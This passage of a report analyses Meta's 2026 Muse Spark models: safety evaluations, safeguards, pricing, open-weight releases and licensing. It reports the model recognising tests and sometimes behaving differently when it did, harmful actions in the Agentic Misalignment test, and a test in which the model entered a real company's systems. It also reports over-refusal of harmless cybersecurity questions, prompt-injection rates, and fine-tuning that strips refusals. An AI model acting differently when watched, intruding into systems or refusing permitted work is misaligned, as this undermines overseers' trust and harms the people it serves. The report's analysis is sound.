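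Meta then looked for this in its own tests. The model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% from internal ones. The difference suggests that its training data included the public tests or discussions of them. Meta also checked whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and found evidence of an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the decision to release the model, and Meta concluded that the problem should not delay the launch.

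Muse Spark does not seem to have been unusually good at recognizing tests. When Meta asked models directly whether they were being tested, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 43.8 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.4. It may have been more likely to mention that it might be in a test, which would make it easier to monitor than a model that recognized tests just as often without mentioning them.

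Meta's reassurance has limits, because searching the model's written reasoning for suspicions of being tested misses any that it leaves out. The penalty on thinking time may have encouraged such omissions, though Meta reported no evidence that it did. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. With access to the weights, outside researchers could have suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and checked whether the model then behaved differently.

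### Safeguards in the weights and in Meta's service

Meta's "moderate or lower" rating applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI. The company's safeguards worked at several levels, and some would not have been included if Meta had published the weights.

| Safeguard | Location | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data | Weights | Remains, but users could teach the model some of the missing material |
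| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Weights | Remains at first, but fine-tuning could weaken or remove it |
| Product instructions and filters | Meta's service | Users could run the model without them |
| Monitoring for persistent misuse and suspicious long-term patterns | Meta's service | Meta could not see what people did with their own copies |

The protection Meta AI added to the model varied by risk. In tests, attackers trying to get help with cybercrime succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against Meta AI, so almost all of the resistance was in the weights. Meta AI's extra caution also led it to wrongly refuse more harmless questions about cybersecurity. It refused 30.3% of them in Instant mode and 17.6% in Thinking mode, compared with 11.0% for the model alone.

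For chemical and biological risks, Meta's summary emphasised that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of dangerous requests in one test and 99.4% in another, ahead of all three competitors. Meta tested Muse Spark as deployed, with its filters, but tested the competing models through their APIs, without any additional filters those companies used in their own apps, so the comparison probably favoured Meta. Because Meta's filters were included, the refusal rates are also little evidence of how the weights would behave on their own.

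The report also suggests that control over the system surrounding a model matters. Even the helpful-only version refused some of the chemical and biological tasks, so Meta rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to forbid such refusals. This reduced refusals enough for Meta to run the tests on both Muse Spark and the open-weight models. Anyone running a model on their own computer can rewrite its system prompt, an option that ordinary users of Meta AI don't have.

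Meta said it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also said its chemical and biological assessment assumed a product with no API, although it was already offering a private API preview to selected partners. Meta put off fully assessing whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced experts develop new kinds of biological weapons until a future deployment required it.

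The same limits apply to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June. Meta gave Contemplating mode the same risk ratings as the original model, but only for use as a text chat inside Meta AI. It prioritized abilities that people could draw out through that chat over those that would need an API or an open-weight release.

Open models were also subject to this kind of review under Meta's rules. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards applied to open, API and closed releases. It also promised further safety reports if it released different versions of Muse Spark or deployed the model in substantially different settings that might carry different risks.

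## Paid access and the release of Muse Spark Open, July to December 2026

On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and began charging developers to use it. Meta made five more releases by mid-October. It kept most of these models closed but published the weights of two.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed |
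| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open weights, Muse Model License |

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the paid API

Meta first sold access to its models through the Meta Model API, which opened with Muse Spark 1.1, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Developers could now connect the model to their own tools and write its standing instructions.

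The best available price figures come from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. Enterprise DNA's directory entry *Muse Spark 1.1* copies them, listing $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At those rates, an agent that reads ten million tokens of code and writes one million would cost $16.75 to run. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists the same prices for the next version.

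Customers could pay much less if they let Meta keep their data. An investor's blog post, *the ads model reimagines ai apis*, estimated the difference at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $454,000 a year for a company that processes a billion tokens a day. By the same estimate, Meta gave up 92% of its revenue from customers who took the discount. According to the post, Meta offered it because records of how people work with a model can be used to train the next one.

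This undermines the main premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, that selling access to models was not Meta's business. The discount gives Meta a second reason to prefer customers on its own servers, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately sends Meta neither fees nor data.

### Cyber risk in version 1.1

In April, Meta had judged Muse Spark's hacking ability too weak to pose a high cyber risk, but that was no longer true in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the new version solved 92.9% of the CyBench hacking challenges on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Its success rates were still below 1% on two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, compared with 14.8% and 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

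Meta concluded that it could not rule out a "high" cyber risk if the model had no safeguards. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower" and released the model.

In August, Meta confirmed that a misconfigured test had let Muse Spark 1.1 enter a real company's system, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The model was evidently a threat to real systems despite its low scores on the hardest hacking tests.

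Other results had improved a great deal since April. On AgentDojo, hidden instructions in the material the model read succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from about 12%. Meta ran this test without external filters, so the improvement was in the weights. On Agentic Misalignment, the test that takes place in a fictional company, the rate of harmful actions fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. That drop is harder to interpret because the test is public and the model's score on a separate test of situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1, so it may also have become better at recognising tests.

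### Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, and Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August alongside a coding tool called Muse Code, and version 1.3 followed within weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of 1.3. Constantin also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, but that this exemption does not cover frontier models. Publishing the weights of a model as strong as 1.3 would therefore probably have done little to reduce Meta's obligations in Europe.

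Meta took a larger step with Muse Wonder, a set of models that Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, described as built to run personal and professional agents. Meta meant them for its Muse personal agent app. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, linked the release to the company's efforts to earn income from subscriptions as well as advertising.

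Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Muse Wonder had brought Meta near the front of the field. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), he ranked the new models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Wang said Meta was keeping Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, adds that Wang described this as Meta's general practice with its most capable models and said strong open releases would continue.

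Security could justify withholding any model that is dangerous enough. Performance is an odder reason to withhold one, and Wang may have meant that Meta did not want to give away its best work.

### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's warning about unreleased models

Muse Glimmer, the first open-weight Muse model, is a small model that Meta distilled from Muse. It has 30 billion parameters and, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, uses all of them for every token. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it can run on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

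In the published results, Glimmer beat Google's Gemma 4 31B on all twelve coding and agent tests. It beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B on seven and lost on the other five, which included operating a computer (65.9 to 75.6) and working at the command line (51.7 to 60.7). The results are respectable, but a model this size competes with other small models, not with the ones Meta sells.

Meta licensed Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, with no limit on a company's users or revenue. The Open Source Initiative's complaints about the Llama terms would not apply to this licence, but releasing only the weights still does not meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI.

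About a month later, Zuckerberg said it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to AiSeek. The danger he described is that a few companies would have abilities nobody else could use. Selling access to those models would also avoid this, which weakens the warning as an argument for open weights. Meta released Muse Wonder as a closed model a few weeks later, which is consistent with the warning only if "releasing" a model doesn't require publishing its weights.

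### The origin of Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters, of which 42 billion are active. It accepts text, images and audio, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented it as a model for coding and long tasks, but did not specify which numbered version of Muse Spark it was.

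Because it came out after version 1.3, many observers suspected that it was a newer model that safety training had "broken", Lambert wrote. He thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with additional safety training, and the evidence supports him:

- Meta's own PyTorch team announced the release under the title *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026). The post says the model builds on the August release and has had extra safety post-training.
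- When Meta released Glimmer, Wang had said the company was preparing to publish the weights of 1.2.
- Muse Spark Open scored only one point below 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, an independent tester's combined benchmark score. Safety training could easily account for so small a drop.

According to the PyTorch team, Muse Spark Open shares a base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3. The two models therefore had the same pretraining, and 1.3's advantage must come from later stages. Outside developers could try to close some of that gap with their own post-training, which costs much less than pretraining a model of this size.

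### Running the model at a desk

Meta said Muse Spark Open was the first model in its class that could run on a desktop, using two of Apple's Mac Studio computers. Memory is the main obstacle. The original model stores each weight in 16 bits, so its weights take up about 1,632 GB, while two Mac Studios have at most 1,024 GB between them. Users therefore have to round the weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation, which can make the answers slightly worse.

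At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 816 GB and fits. Its speed then depends on how quickly the computers can read the weights. The model must read its 42 billion active parameters, or 42 GB at this precision, for every token it writes, and each Mac reads 1.2 terabytes per second. In the simplest arrangement, one machine holds the first half of the model's layers and the other holds the second half. The second machine has to wait for the first, and the first cannot start on the next token until the second has finished the current one. For a single user, the pair therefore reads no faster than one machine:

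$$\frac{1{,}200\ \text{GB per second}}{42\ \text{GB per token}} \approx 29\ \text{tokens per second}$$

This is an upper limit, since it leaves out the time spent on calculation and on passing data between the machines.

Apple's own tests used a smaller, 4-bit version of the model that takes up about 493 GB (*Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA*, 2026). That nearly fills the 512 GB in one machine and leaves too little room for the intermediate calculations, so the model still needs two machines. If the active parameters shrink in the same proportion, each token requires reading about 25 GB, and the limit for two machines working in turn rises to about 47 tokens per second.

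Apple also split each layer across several machines so that they could read the weights simultaneously. Four Mac Studios produced just over 36 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. Their combined memory could in theory have supplied the weights for about 190 tokens per second, so most of the time went on other things, probably including the exchange of partial results between machines. Laboratories and small companies are more likely than people at home to buy four top-specification workstations.

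Most users will probably rent the model instead. On the day of release, Meta listed seven companies that offered it through an API, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Others were already making their own versions. Unsloth, which compresses models for ordinary hardware, published smaller copies as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

### Its standing among open models

Lambert judged that the "most capable US open-weight model" trailed two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. He placed its performance somewhere above Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

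Lambert agreed with Meta's claim about American models and said the lead was large. He estimated that the release had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without it and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He also mentioned rumours of several strong American releases to come, so his mid-October ranking may not have lasted.

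He expected many people to use Muse Spark Open even though Chinese models were stronger. In his analysis, Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. That pattern gives some support to Wang's reported wish in April for developers to have an open model made in the United States. Meta could offer a model that many companies would prefer without beating GLM-5.3.

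### The Muse Model License

Glimmer's simple terms did not carry over to the larger model. Lambert said the Muse Model License contains nearly all the restrictions that he had criticised in other open models over several years, and made four objections:

1. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". The Llama licence had a similar rule, and Lambert said almost nobody complies with such terms.
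2. Companies above a revenue limit need a separate licence from Meta.
3. Users must accept Meta's acceptable use policy, which by the standards of open-source software means that the model is not open source.
4. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use its answers to train other models.

The revenue limit will probably matter most. Lambert put it at $20 million a month across a company's entire business, or $240 million a year. Llama's threshold of 700 million users affected only a handful of the world's largest companies, but many mid-sized firms have revenue of $240 million. On Lambert's reading, a supermarket chain of that size would need Meta's permission to put the model in its shopping app, even if the app earned nothing. He noted that the licence does allow internal research and applications.

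Meta gave no figure in its announcement. It described "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. AiSeek reported this as "most developers", which Meta did not claim but which may be true, since most developers work for themselves or for companies well below the limit.

A reasonable commercial argument for the limit is that a hosting company can download Muse Spark Open and sell access to it in competition with Meta's own API, without having paid for any of the training. According to Lambert, other developers of open models have set similar limits so they can negotiate a share of the resale revenue.

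The clause on outputs is harder to defend. Bloomberg had reported that Meta used other companies' open models to train Avocado. If so, Meta benefited from using those models in a way that its own licence does not clearly allow others to use Meta's.

Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He wrote that people had not yet been choosing models based on their licences, but he considered a complicated custom licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. The risk is probably greatest with large companies, because their lawyers read licences and they have the most to lose in court.

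### Safety once the weights are public

Meta had found that without safeguards, version 1.1 reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons and might reach it for cyberattacks. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version of the same family, so its underlying abilities are unlikely to be much less dangerous. With open weights, Meta loses the safeguards in its own service and has to rely mainly on the model's training.

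Meta therefore gave the model more safety training before publishing it, to make it harder to misuse when run without external filters. Meta also said it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which succeeded the rules it had used in April, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta should have published that report before the weights, because it cannot reverse their release.

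The extra training should help against someone who downloads the model and asks it for something dangerous. It may do much less against malicious fine-tuning, which Meta did not test in April because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Users now have them, but the October announcement does not mention such a test. The announcement directs developers to TorchTitan, a free tool that supported fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open from the first day. Honest developers need this tool to adapt the model, but it works just as well for removing the model's refusals.

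The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends using Muse Spark Open within a larger system that has its own guardrails. A bank or hospital will probably do this, but an attacker has no reason to follow the advice.

The best argument for the release is that it may have added little danger. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already available and more capable overall, so an attacker did not have to wait for Meta. But the Artificial Analysis index measures general ability, and a model that scores lower on it can still be better at virology or easier to strip of its refusals. To measure the added risk, Meta would need to fine-tune all three models to stop refusing, then compare them on dangerous tasks.
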